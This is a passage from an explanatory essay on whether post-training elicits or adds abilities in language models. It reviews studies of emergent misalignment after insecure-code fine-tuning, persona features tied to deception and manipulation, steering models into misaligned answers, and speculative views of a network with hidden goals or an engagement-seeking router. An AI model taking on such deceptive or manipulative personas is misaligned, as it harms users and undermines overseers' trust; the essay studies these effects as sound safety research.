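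The effect was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and using 120 correct answers about health instead lowered it to 0.5%. So few health examples more plausibly shifted the model back toward a character it still had than taught it ethics from nothing.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar results in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they compared four open models before and after misalignment training. Features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters grew stronger, while features for safety and for the assistant's identity grew weaker. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The team also searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text connected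 with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* comes closer to a causal test. It takes a small set of persona directions from a model before the harmful fine-tuning and removes them from the activations throughout that fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the same directions to the model without the harmful fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. So the directions existed before the harmful fine-tuning, and the misalignment depended on them. But the model had already been through post-training, so the directions might have formed then.

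*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts directions for character traits from early pretraining checkpoints and finds that they still steer the same traits in the finished assistant. It concludes that post-training strengthens or weakens these traits, and that most of the weakening happens during direct preference optimization.

The evidence so far concerns traits, most of them bad. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant character itself. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. In each role, the models answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions, for 1,200 answers per role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the answers in which the model had really taken on the role. They then looked for the directions along which these averages differed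 most.

The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end, but somewhere in the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles. Steering along this axis changes the identity the model gives. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it normally gave its own. When it was steered away from the Assistant, it gave the name Alex Carter and described itself as a software developer with over ten years' experience.

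To test whether the axis predates post-training, Lu and colleagues ran the tuned model's role-play answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found nearly the same main directions. This is limited evidence, because the tuned model had written the text and the base model only had to register the differences in it. In a second experiment, the base models wrote the text themselves. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis found in their tuned counterparts and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". With stronger steering, the speakers were more often therapists, consultants and the like, and less often people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis derives mainly from helpful human characters already present in the base model and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

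Marks and colleagues acknowledge a bias in this whole line of work. Features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, so researchers may find the inherited ones first. The method of Wang and colleagues is especially prone to this bias because it uses a dictionary of features built from pretraining text, which tends to describe any change in terms of what the model learned in pretraining. The steering results show that the inherited features matter, but they don't rule out other changes.

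### Could the theory have explained the opposite?

A commenter made a sharper objection when the essay appeared online. If training on insecure code had left models harmless in every other respect, a supporter could have argued that the theory predicted this, because most people who write insecure code are well-meaning but poorly trained. Neither result supports the theory if it can explain both, so the commenter wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

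One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples do not look like honest mistakes. The author estimated that about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that lets every user of a machine read, alter and run a file. The author said that a null result would not have been strong evidence against the theory, but that counting it in favour would have been absurd. The commenter was not convinced, arguing that real programmers use that command to get rid of error messages and that, because bad engineers far outnumber competent saboteurs, insecure code should still suggest a bad engineer. The author answered that the comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning, so the rarity of malice cancels out. Malicious answers are still uncommon after fine-tuning, but more common than before.

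The author is right about the direction of the change. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of saboteur against bad engineer rise whenever the saboteur was the more likely source of the example, however rare saboteurs are. But the size of the change is a problem for the strict view. If each example were 1% more likely to come from the saboteur, 6,000 independent examples would multiply the odds by 1.01^6000, which is more than 10^25. The bad engineer would be effectively ruled out and the Assistant should be thoroughly malicious, but Betley and colleagues saw malicious answers in only 6% to 20% of samples. Two things could explain the gap: a saboteur might behave normally outside conversations about code, and the examples are so similar that 6,000 of them may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. But both explanations were added after the fact, and the theory doesn't predict how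 much misalignment to expect.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the theory does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether it will account for all the model's behaviour.

The bird names are harder to explain away, as the commenter conceded, because doing so would require many living people on the internet to use obsolete bird names for fun. The security-course control also supports the case for selection. If bad training data simply damaged a model, we would not expect a change in the request to protect it.

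A better test is to change the prior and see whether the Assistant changes with it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly, or well, to the pretraining data. After post-training, the assistants behaved worse or better to match. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a more detailed version. Its pretraining data included invented text about an assistant with a written constitution, a list of numbered values. Although the fine-tuning data left out every example that cited certain articles of the constitution, the finished assistant cited them anyway, so it must have got them from pretraining. The method lowered the rate of misaligned answers only when the fine-tuning data matched the character described in pretraining. We would expect this from the rule too, because a character with a high prior still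 needs examples that favour it over the others.

### What else might steer the output

Even if the Assistant is a character from pretraining, something else might influence what the model writes. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on this without choosing between them. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. People who hold this view call the network a shoggoth, after a monster in horror fiction. At the other extreme, the network has no goals and runs the Assistant the way an operating system runs a program. In between, post-training might build a simple router that selects which character speaks. A router trained to keep users engaged could switch to a new personality whenever the user seemed bored, and the system would then pursue engagement even though no character in it cared about that. Marks and colleagues also consider a hidden actor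 who plays the Assistant unfaithfully, and a story that leads the Assistant to an outcome it never intended.

They do report an experiment that is hard to reconcile with the strict one. A user's message says that a coin flip will decide the model's task. If the coin lands heads, the model must work out the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice. If it lands tails, the model must write a program that calculates how much poison to put in a city's water supply to do the most harm. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The team built 50 versions from five tasks that the Assistant likes and five that it dislikes, swapping which task was assigned to heads, and the bias towards the liked task appeared across them. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave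 each side about 50%.

The user reports that coin toss before the Assistant has spoken. If post-training had only determined which character speaks in the Assistant's turns, the model should still have given heads and tails equal probability. Supporters of each view explain the bias differently. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own, it may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may leak into the other voices. Leakage seems the simplest explanation, since the bias exactly matches the Assistant's known preferences and shows no sign of any other goal. Even so, leakage is more than conditioning, because training on one character's lines has changed what the model predicts about a coin.

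*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises a different difficulty by proposing that harmful fine-tuning both makes a model more likely to play darker characters and damages its ability to keep characters distinct. The researchers had models from four families, including GPT-4o, play various people and fill in a questionnaire about moral values, before and after training on insecure code. If the proposal is right, some behaviour after harmful training belongs to no character and results from the model's reduced ability to play one. This would not count against the claim that the Assistant was selected from characters the model could already play.

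### Traits and skills

Together, the experiments are good evidence that pretraining supplies much of the Assistant's character, but we learn far less from them about its abilities. Giving bad advice takes little skill, and GPT-4o could surely have described a bank robbery or written a vulnerable program before it was fine-tuned. None of these teams set out to measure whether fine-tuning let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

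Lu and colleagues come closest to measuring traits and skills side by side. Whenever the model's position on the Assistant axis falls below a set value as it writes, their method moves it back up to that value. On prompts that try to talk the model into a harmful role, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60%. Despite this large change in character, scores did not fall on the only four skill tests they used, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

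The 90% ceiling in the worked example likewise depends on the assumption that training leaves the expert exactly as competent as before. Marks and colleagues do not make that assumption. They say the idea that post-training only elicits existing abilities is poorly understood, and they cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), whose small models appear to have learned to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning.

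## The case that post-training adds skills

People who think that post-training adds skills agree with their opponents that if a base model already has an ability, a few fine-tuning examples should be enough to bring it out, and more should make little difference. But they point to tasks on which scores keep rising as researchers add examples. They also point to things a base model can't have learned, such as news from after its training data ends, and to skills that a small model plainly lacks, such as making a legal move in chess.

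### Scores that keep rising

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the prediction on tasks that standard benchmarks can score. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They avoided the chat versions because developers have probably already tuned those heavily for the same tasks. For each task, they trained the smaller models on 100 examples, then 500, then 1,000 and so on until the examples ran out.

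The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K, with 7,500 training examples), programming, following precise instructions, and "multi-hop" questions, which require the model to combine two facts. One such question is which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model must first recall that the actress was Shirley Temple.

The team found that accuracy *P*, in per cent, follows a power law in the number of examples *D*:

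*P* = *a* · *D*^(1/*b*),

with separate values of *a* and *b* for each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, *a* = 19.47 and *b* = 7.66, so ten times as many examples multiply the score by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. The fitted curves for three models of similar size give these GSM8K scores:

| Training examples | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 21% | 36% |
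| 1,000 | 15% | 33% | 48% |
| 7,500 | 22% | 49% | 62% |

None of the three curves levels off. Raghavendra and colleagues saw a similar trend for Llama 3 8B on GSM1k, a private set of comparable problems, so leaked test answers are unlikely to explain the rise. But the formula can't hold forever, because the Llama 3 curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. On some tasks the curve is nearly flat. In programming, going from 100 to 10,000 examples raises Llama 3 8B's score only from 33% to 40%.

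The table also contains evidence for the other side. Llama 3 8B does better after 100 examples than Llama 2 7B after 7,500, and most of that difference must come from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues accept this. They found that the better base model stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning, and conclude that pretraining prepares a model to learn more from later examples.

To find out what the models learned from the extra examples, the team had GPT-4o sort their wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors fell sharply within the first 100 examples and then stayed low, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size. The team also reports that the total number of mistakes correlates more strongly with reasoning errors than with formatting errors, with *r*² of 0.98 against 0.93 in mathematics. With only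 four versions of the model to compare, that difference means little. The timing is better evidence, because a model that had learned the format within 100 examples must have been improving at something else after that.

Another of their experiments examined preference votes, which people had used to test the hypothesis. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. The first solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using the LIMA team's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model 0.24% of the time. The judge did favour the more accurate model on multi-hop questions, but a researcher who relied on its votes in mathematics would have picked the less accurate one.

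A rising score shows that the model's default answer is improving, since the team posed the test questions without worked examples in the prompt, but not necessarily that the model is learning a new skill. Answering correctly by default is the strictest sense in which a model can already do something. A base model that solves a problem in one attempt out of five might need thousands of examples before it solves it in three out of five, and supporters of elicitation would say that this training made an existing ability reliable. Similarly, someone who understands long division may still need hundreds of exercises to stop making slips. The prediction that a few examples will bring out an existing ability is therefore less safe than both sides assume. In a later blog post, *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, Raghavendra concedes part of this point, writing that many of a base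 model's capabilities are hard to use, which makes it hard to say whether the model has learned them at all.

### The argument from practice

Nathan Lambert, who builds assistants and was lead author of *Tulu 3*, calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025). He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but that those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta wouldn't train its Llama chat models on LIMA's dataset alone. He adds that base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then do better on a range of reasoning tests, which he doesn't consider a change of style.

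Even so, Lambert thinks elicitation is the better account of post-training. He compares it to Formula 1, where most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then find much of their speed by adjusting the aerodynamics. His own team raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct, an open model, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged. He thinks Raghavendra and colleagues have shown that post-training can teach new skills, but that bringing out existing behaviour is far more efficient. When nobody knows whether a skill is new, he thinks it is usually safer to assume the model picked it up in pretraining. The paper on OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics dataset, reports gains from fine-tuning on up to 14.3 million examples, which looks like teaching, but Lambert answers that the vast majority of the gain came early.

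Lambert rejects the claim that fine-tuning teaches only style, but he largely accepts that a model's abilities come from pretraining. His position is easier to defend because he counts the last, high-quality part of pretraining as post-training. By that definition, post-training would include the 100 billion selected tokens in Olmo 3's base training, and it is hard to believe that so much material only brought out what the model could already do.

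Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a later lecture, gives further evidence against the "just style" view. In Tulu 3, preference training, the step critics had most readily dismissed as cosmetic, improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following as well as making the model chattier. The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams report similarly broad gains. However, the gains depend on how developers do the training. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2023 that preference training had pleased human judges but lowered benchmark scores.

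### New facts

It is hard to know whether a base model already had a skill. Facts are easier to check, because researchers can choose events that happened after the pretraining data ends. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the date they give for the end of Llama 3 8B's data. They wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each event, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus) and who that artist's father is.

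They then fine-tuned the base model on the direct questions, with answers that restated the event. They did the same with a copy they had already fine-tuned on older multi-hop questions, which contained none of the news.

| Model | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before the news | 8% | 12% |
| Base model, after the news | 65% | 37% |
| Reasoning-tuned model, before the news | 32% | 27% |
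| Reasoning-tuned model, after the news | 81% | 55% |

The direct scores could be pure memorisation, since the models trained on those very questions. The two-step questions were new to them, so the rise there shows that fine-tuning can give a model facts it can use. Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that a model tuned for reasoning learns new facts better, but their figures support this only weakly. The reasoning-tuned model gained 28 points on two-step questions and the base model 25, so most of the gap between them existed before either was trained on the news. A starting score of 32% on events supposedly new to the model also suggests that it could guess some answers, or that some of the news was in its pretraining data. The earlier tuning clearly helped the model use facts placed in the prompt. When the prompt included the event alongside the question, the reasoning-tuned model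 rose to 71% on two-step questions and the base model to 34%.

Earlier the same year, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how quickly a model learns new facts and what it loses by doing so. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and simple questions such as where a given place is. They tested which facts the model already knew by asking each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong, so a fact didn't count as unknown just because one prompt or one attempt failed.

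The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had fitted them all, and its accuracy had fallen. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the trade-off in a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*,

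where *k* and *u* are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has fitted, each as a fraction of the whole training set. With an even mix, a model that had fitted only the known half would score about 40.6%, and one that had fitted everything about 36.4%. The loss was far worse when all the training facts were unknown. On test questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% once the model had learned its new facts completely.

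Gekhman and colleagues took these results to support the view that models get their knowledge mainly from pretraining and learn from fine-tuning how to use it. The slow learning fits that view. Whether the damage also fits depends on its cause, which Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues investigated in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model learned about 95% of the unknown facts, while its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. When they left out the unknown facts, that accuracy stayed high.

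They then removed most of the damage with self-distillation, which uses an earlier copy of the same model as the teacher rather than a stronger model. The team trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and continued training with a penalty for token probabilities that moved away from the copy's. The model learned nearly as many new facts as it had without the penalty, and the drop on old ones shrank to about 2 points.

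A second experiment suggests that the loss came from new names resembling real ones. The team invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some had names combined from real ones (Bergamo and Pasadena became "Bergadena"), and others had random codes. The model learned up to a million of these facts perfectly. Learning a million name-like places lowered its score on real places by 39 points, while learning coded places never lowered it by more than 4. If the network had simply been running out of room, the codes should have done as much harm.

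Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of memory, in which a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to the similarity between the network's representations of their subjects. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the network's answer for Milan towards Greece. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding from other researchers, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

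The damage is therefore a side effect that better training can largely avoid, and it doesn't show that fine-tuning can't add knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues allow that the training may have made some of the old facts harder to recall without erasing them. In another test they updated only the network's attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model then answered 95% of the known training questions but learned only 1% of the unknown facts. So a fine-tuning run can teach the form of an answer with almost no new content, as the superficial alignment hypothesis supposes, but other runs teach thousands of facts. Zhou and colleagues could accept this, because they wrote that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, but a new skill would be harder to reconcile with the hypothesis.

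### Chess

A missing skill is easier to identify in very small language models. Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, used OPT-125M and TinyStories-28M, which have 125 million and 28 million parameters. The prompt listed each chess piece and its square and asked for White's next move. Before fine-tuning, neither model produced a legal move in any of 1,000 positions. Nor did any of eight other models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 8B. The larger models may have failed partly because the notation was unusual, since Llama's training data surely included a good deal about chess. But it is hard to imagine a prompt that would make TinyStories-28M play sound chess.

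Fauber then fine-tuned both small models on between 1,000 and 1,000,000 moves from master games. After a million moves, OPT-125M nearly always proposed a legal move in positions from the same collection. The collection held 10 million moves but only about 80,000 distinct pairs of position and move, so the model had probably seen most of the test positions in training, which makes the result less impressive. Fauber acknowledges the overlap for common openings.

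A fairer test uses 1,000 puzzles from a separate book, in which White can give check or checkmate in one move. After training on 1,000 examples, OPT-125M proposed a legal move in 16% of the puzzles and a legal check or checkmate in 1%. With a million examples, those rates rose to 60% and 12%. The model was evidently learning something about how the pieces move, though slowly and incompletely. Its default answers also understated what it had learned, so even a skill that fine-tuning has just taught may need some elicitation. When a program sampled its answers more randomly and allowed up to 100 tries at a legal move, the model found one in over 99% of the puzzles and gave check or checkmate in 24%.

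In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) doubts that chess-trained language models understand the game and argues that pattern-matching largely explains their high scores. To support this, Tang trained KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model, from scratch using only positions paired with their best moves. On puzzles that require checkmate in one to three moves, the best version of KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6% of positions. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that another team had fine-tuned on a large collection of chess games and writing about chess, did so in 27.9%.

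KinGPT's skill was narrow. A version trained only on positions from games between a chess engine and weaker versions of itself found the right move 2.2% of the time, and most of its moves were illegal. Tang blames the kind of position in the training data, but the version trained only on puzzles had about 240 times as many positions to learn from, so the amount of data could also explain the poor result. ChessGPT was also unreliable. Its makers had reported that telling the model how good its position was raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%, but on Tang's puzzles a similar hint raised it only from 27.9% to 30.5%.

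Whether ChessGPT understands chess matters less here than whether its base model could already find the moves. That base model, RedPajama-3B, found 2.0% of them in ten attempts, while ChessGPT found 27.9% in one attempt and 58.7% in ten. Fine-tuning therefore improved more than the default answer, and even if the resulting skill is brittle pattern-matching, the base model did not show it. RedPajama did reach 21.2% when a chess engine checked each move and a program told the model why the engine had rejected it. Some of that success came from the checker steering the model away from bad moves, but it suggests that the base model can do more than ten unaided attempts show.

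KinGPT had no pretraining on ordinary text, so everything it could do came from examples of the task. If about 13 million positions can teach a model a skill from scratch, a fine-tuning run of similar size may also add a skill, rather than only bring out one the model already had.

### Ciphers, and the promise of cheapness

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers. A cipher seems easy to teach, since its rule may fit in a sentence, so the difficulty suggests that fine-tuning is a poor way to supply a skill that pretraining left out. The result also lends some support to the argument from small datasets, because if missing skills are slow to learn, a skill that appears after a thousand examples was probably already present.

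But a model can struggle to learn something and still learn it. If slow learning is a sign of a missing ability, then the slow progress of Fauber's models suggests that they were learning chess rather than revealing an ability they already had. The rise in GSM8K scores is harder to interpret, because practice can also make an existing ability more reliable.

Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis reply more simply that it is a more modest claim than its critics suppose. A commenter on a critical forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objected that the hypothesis was never about preventing all harmful or false answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* gives a formal version of this modest reading, on which pretraining makes high performance easy to reach. On that reading, the hypothesis can be true even though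 the last points of accuracy take thousands more examples.

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the reply is partly right. On the fitted curve, 100 examples bring the model to 36%, more than half its score with 7,500. But the model gained the other 26 points, about a quarter of the test, after most of the formatting errors had gone. Other models did not reach high performance with little training. Llama 2 7B scores 15% after a thousand examples, and OPT-125M solved 1% of its chess puzzles. Whether the modest hypothesis holds can vary by model and task, depending on what the model learned in pretraining.

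The reply also leaves out part of the original claim. Zhou and colleagues said that fine-tuning teaches a model which format to use. The reply is only about how much training is needed, so someone can accept it and still believe that the first hundred examples taught Llama 3 a format and the next seven thousand taught it to reason. To tell whether the later examples taught it to reason or only made its reasoning more reliable, someone would have to measure how often the base model solves the same problems when it has many attempts and a good prompt.

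## Measuring how much fine-tuning adds

Supporters of elicitation have used different units to show how little fine-tuning seems to need. LIMA used a thousand examples, URIAL used a page of prompt, and Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers. These amounts can't be compared directly, and it isn't clear how small any of them has to be to count as evidence. Two lines of research convert such amounts into bits. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues ask how long a program must be to make a model do a task. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) ask how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples.

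### The shortest program that does a task

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task T as a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring answers. For school word problems, the rule gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, so a program's score is the share of problems it solves. The complexity of the task at performance level δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

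C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

This program gets no outside help. To solve 90% of word problems, it would have to contain its own account of English and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A second quantity lets the program read a model's weights, written θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }.

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

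I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

If the shortest program for a task took a billion bits without the model and ten thousand with access to it, the model would be supplying all but ten thousand of the bits. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a high C(T_δ) but a low C(T_δ | θ) when θ is a pretrained model. The team sees no principled cut-off for "low", so it plots performance against program length instead.

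No algorithm can compute these shortest lengths in general. But the length of any program that works is an upper bound on the shortest length, so researchers can look for short programs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds. A data program stores some training examples, fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and answers the questions. An adapter program stores a small set of trained numbers, usually for LoRA, a method that adds small matrices to the network's own. A prompt program stores text to put in front of each question.

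The examples and prompts take up little space because the model itself compresses them. A token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 99% takes less than 0.02. The length of a program includes its Python script but not the standard software libraries.

The team tested pretrained versions of SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, at 7 and 32 billion. Without help, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The scripts take up at least 2,080 of those bits whichever method the program uses, which leaves at most about 2,300 for everything else, enough for a compressed prompt or a handful of examples.

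A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score for English-to-French translation from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches reference translations. The models reached their best scores at following exact instructions, such as writing only in lower case, with much longer programs of slightly more than 10⁷ bits (1.25 megabytes).

A GSM8K program of 151 kilobytes, about 275 times as long as the first, raised Olmo 3 32B's score only from 72.2% to 78.4%, and longer programs did not substantially improve on that. Since a short program can bring a model to 72% while going higher takes a far longer one, anyone who calls an ability "superficial" has to specify the level of performance they mean. This is the team's answer to Raghavendra and colleagues, who had treated steadily rising scores as evidence against the hypothesis.

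### Before and after post-training

The team also compared untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models. For Olmo 3 7B, the best program solved 1.1% of GSM8K with random weights, while the best with pretrained weights solved 67.6%. Programs of these kinds could therefore do almost nothing without pretraining.

For pretrained SmolLM3, accuracy on GSM8K levelled off only when programs reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits improved accuracy little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training lets much shorter programs achieve it.

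The 6.2-gigabyte figure probably exaggerates the contrast. SmolLM3's 3 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is about 6 gigabytes, so a program of that length evidently stores a complete new set of weights. Anyone with the pretrained model, the training data and the training script could recreate those weights. The team estimates the GSM8K training data at about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that repeated the training run should be over a thousand times shorter. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B reached its best GSM8K score with 5 × 10⁶ bits, which is still 500 times as many as a post-trained model needs.

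Earlier training for the tests may explain part of this gap. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and the instruction-following test in post-training, and a model already trained for a test should need little further help with it. To check, the team repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They plot these results but don't discuss them or state how much of the saving remains.

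The later checkpoints also differ from the earlier ones by more than post-training, because the team counts only the first stage of base training as pretraining. After that stage, SmolLM3 trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before its post-training began. Olmo 3 trained on another 150 billion, including some instructions and worked reasoning.

One result favours the view that later training adds skills. The best score that any program got from pretrained SmolLM3 on GSM8K was 58.4%, even though the programs included fine-tuning all its weights on 395,000 examples. The post-trained model reached 82.8%. The search may have missed a better program for the pretrained model, but the later training appears to have raised the model's highest achievable score as well as making good scores easier to get.

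### Counting bits while a model learns

Donoway and colleagues use a quantity called excess description length (EDL) to measure the learning itself, rather than the result of training, which program length describes. They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Alice has a set of questions with the correct answers, and Bob has only the questions. If Alice sends Bob the answers, he can train his copy and end up with the same model as hers.

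She sends them one at a time. She encodes each answer using the model's current predictions, so an answer to which the model gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. Bob decodes it, both of them train their copies on it, and the copies stay identical. As the model improves, the answers become cheaper to send. Then

EDL = Σ −log₂ *p*ᵢ − *n* · *L*,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave the *i*th answer just before training on it, *n* is the number of answers, and *L* is the average cost of a new answer under the final model. The sum is everything that Alice sent. The second term is what the same number of new answers would still cost after training. The difference is what the model absorbed that helps it with new questions.

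Suppose each question has four possible answers, and two models both start by giving each answer a 25% chance. With either model, Alice needs 2 bits to send the first answer. One model already has the skill and only has to learn what sort of answer is wanted. After one example, it gives the right answer a 93% chance, so each later answer takes 0.1 bits. Alice sends 2 + 99 × 0.1 = 11.9 bits for 100 answers. Sending 100 new answers with the final model would take 10 bits, so the EDL is 11.9 − 10 = 1.9 bits.

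The other model has to learn the skill. Suppose the cost of an answer falls in a straight line from 2 bits to 0.1 bits over 1,000 examples and then stays there. After 100 examples Alice has sent about 190.6 bits, but a new answer still costs 1.81 bits, so the EDL is 190.6 − 181 = 9.6 bits. Continuing the calculation gives these figures:

| Training examples | Skill present: EDL in bits | Per example | Skill learned: EDL in bits | Per example |
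|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 0.019 | 9.6 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.002 | 951 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.0002 | 951 | 0.095 |

The two models match in accuracy both before and after fine-tuning, but one has absorbed 500 times as much information. The EDL per example falls from the start if the skill was already present, but rises until the skill is complete and then falls if the model has to learn it. Donoway and colleagues derive a similar curve for a task made up of *K* separate concepts, each of which the model must see before it can handle it. That curve peaks at about 1.79*K* examples, or 179 for 100 concepts.

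Memorising answers does not raise the EDL. If the answers were random, the model could memorise all of them, but each new one would still take 2 bits to encode, so the EDL would be about zero. Learning the answer format does raise it, usually early in training, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the words that contain the answer.

The measure also depends on the training method. With a low learning rate, for example, the model predicts the answers poorly for longer at the start of training, so comparisons are only fair between runs that use the same method. The theory so far covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

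### What elicitation and teaching cost

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach a large part of its best performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

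Sorting tasks into "elicited" and "taught" would be circular if it relied on the bit counts alone. In their most useful experiment, Donoway and colleagues created the difference themselves. They first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, then measured how it learned a task that required that skill. The task now needed 10 to 100 times less information, and the curve changed from the one typical of teaching to the one typical of elicitation. This is good evidence that a model needs much less information to learn a task when it already has the required skill.

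Elicitation and teaching also differ in how much an adapter can hold. Adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once they had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, and more than a threshold above 1 bit for teaching. Donoway and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for these values.

One model may need to learn much more than another to do the same task. In the group's own chess experiments, the small models apparently had to learn the puzzles from scratch. Willison (2024) describes tests by the blogger Dynomight in which three worked examples in the prompt greatly improved the chess of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Willison suspects that OpenAI's models can play chess because their pretraining data included chess games.

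Needing a lot of fine-tuning to bring out an ability doesn't prove that the model lacked it, because fine-tuning may be a poor way to elicit it. A 2024 forum post, *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, argues that this can happen with GPT-3.5's chess. It notes that a good text predictor can imitate both weak and strong players.

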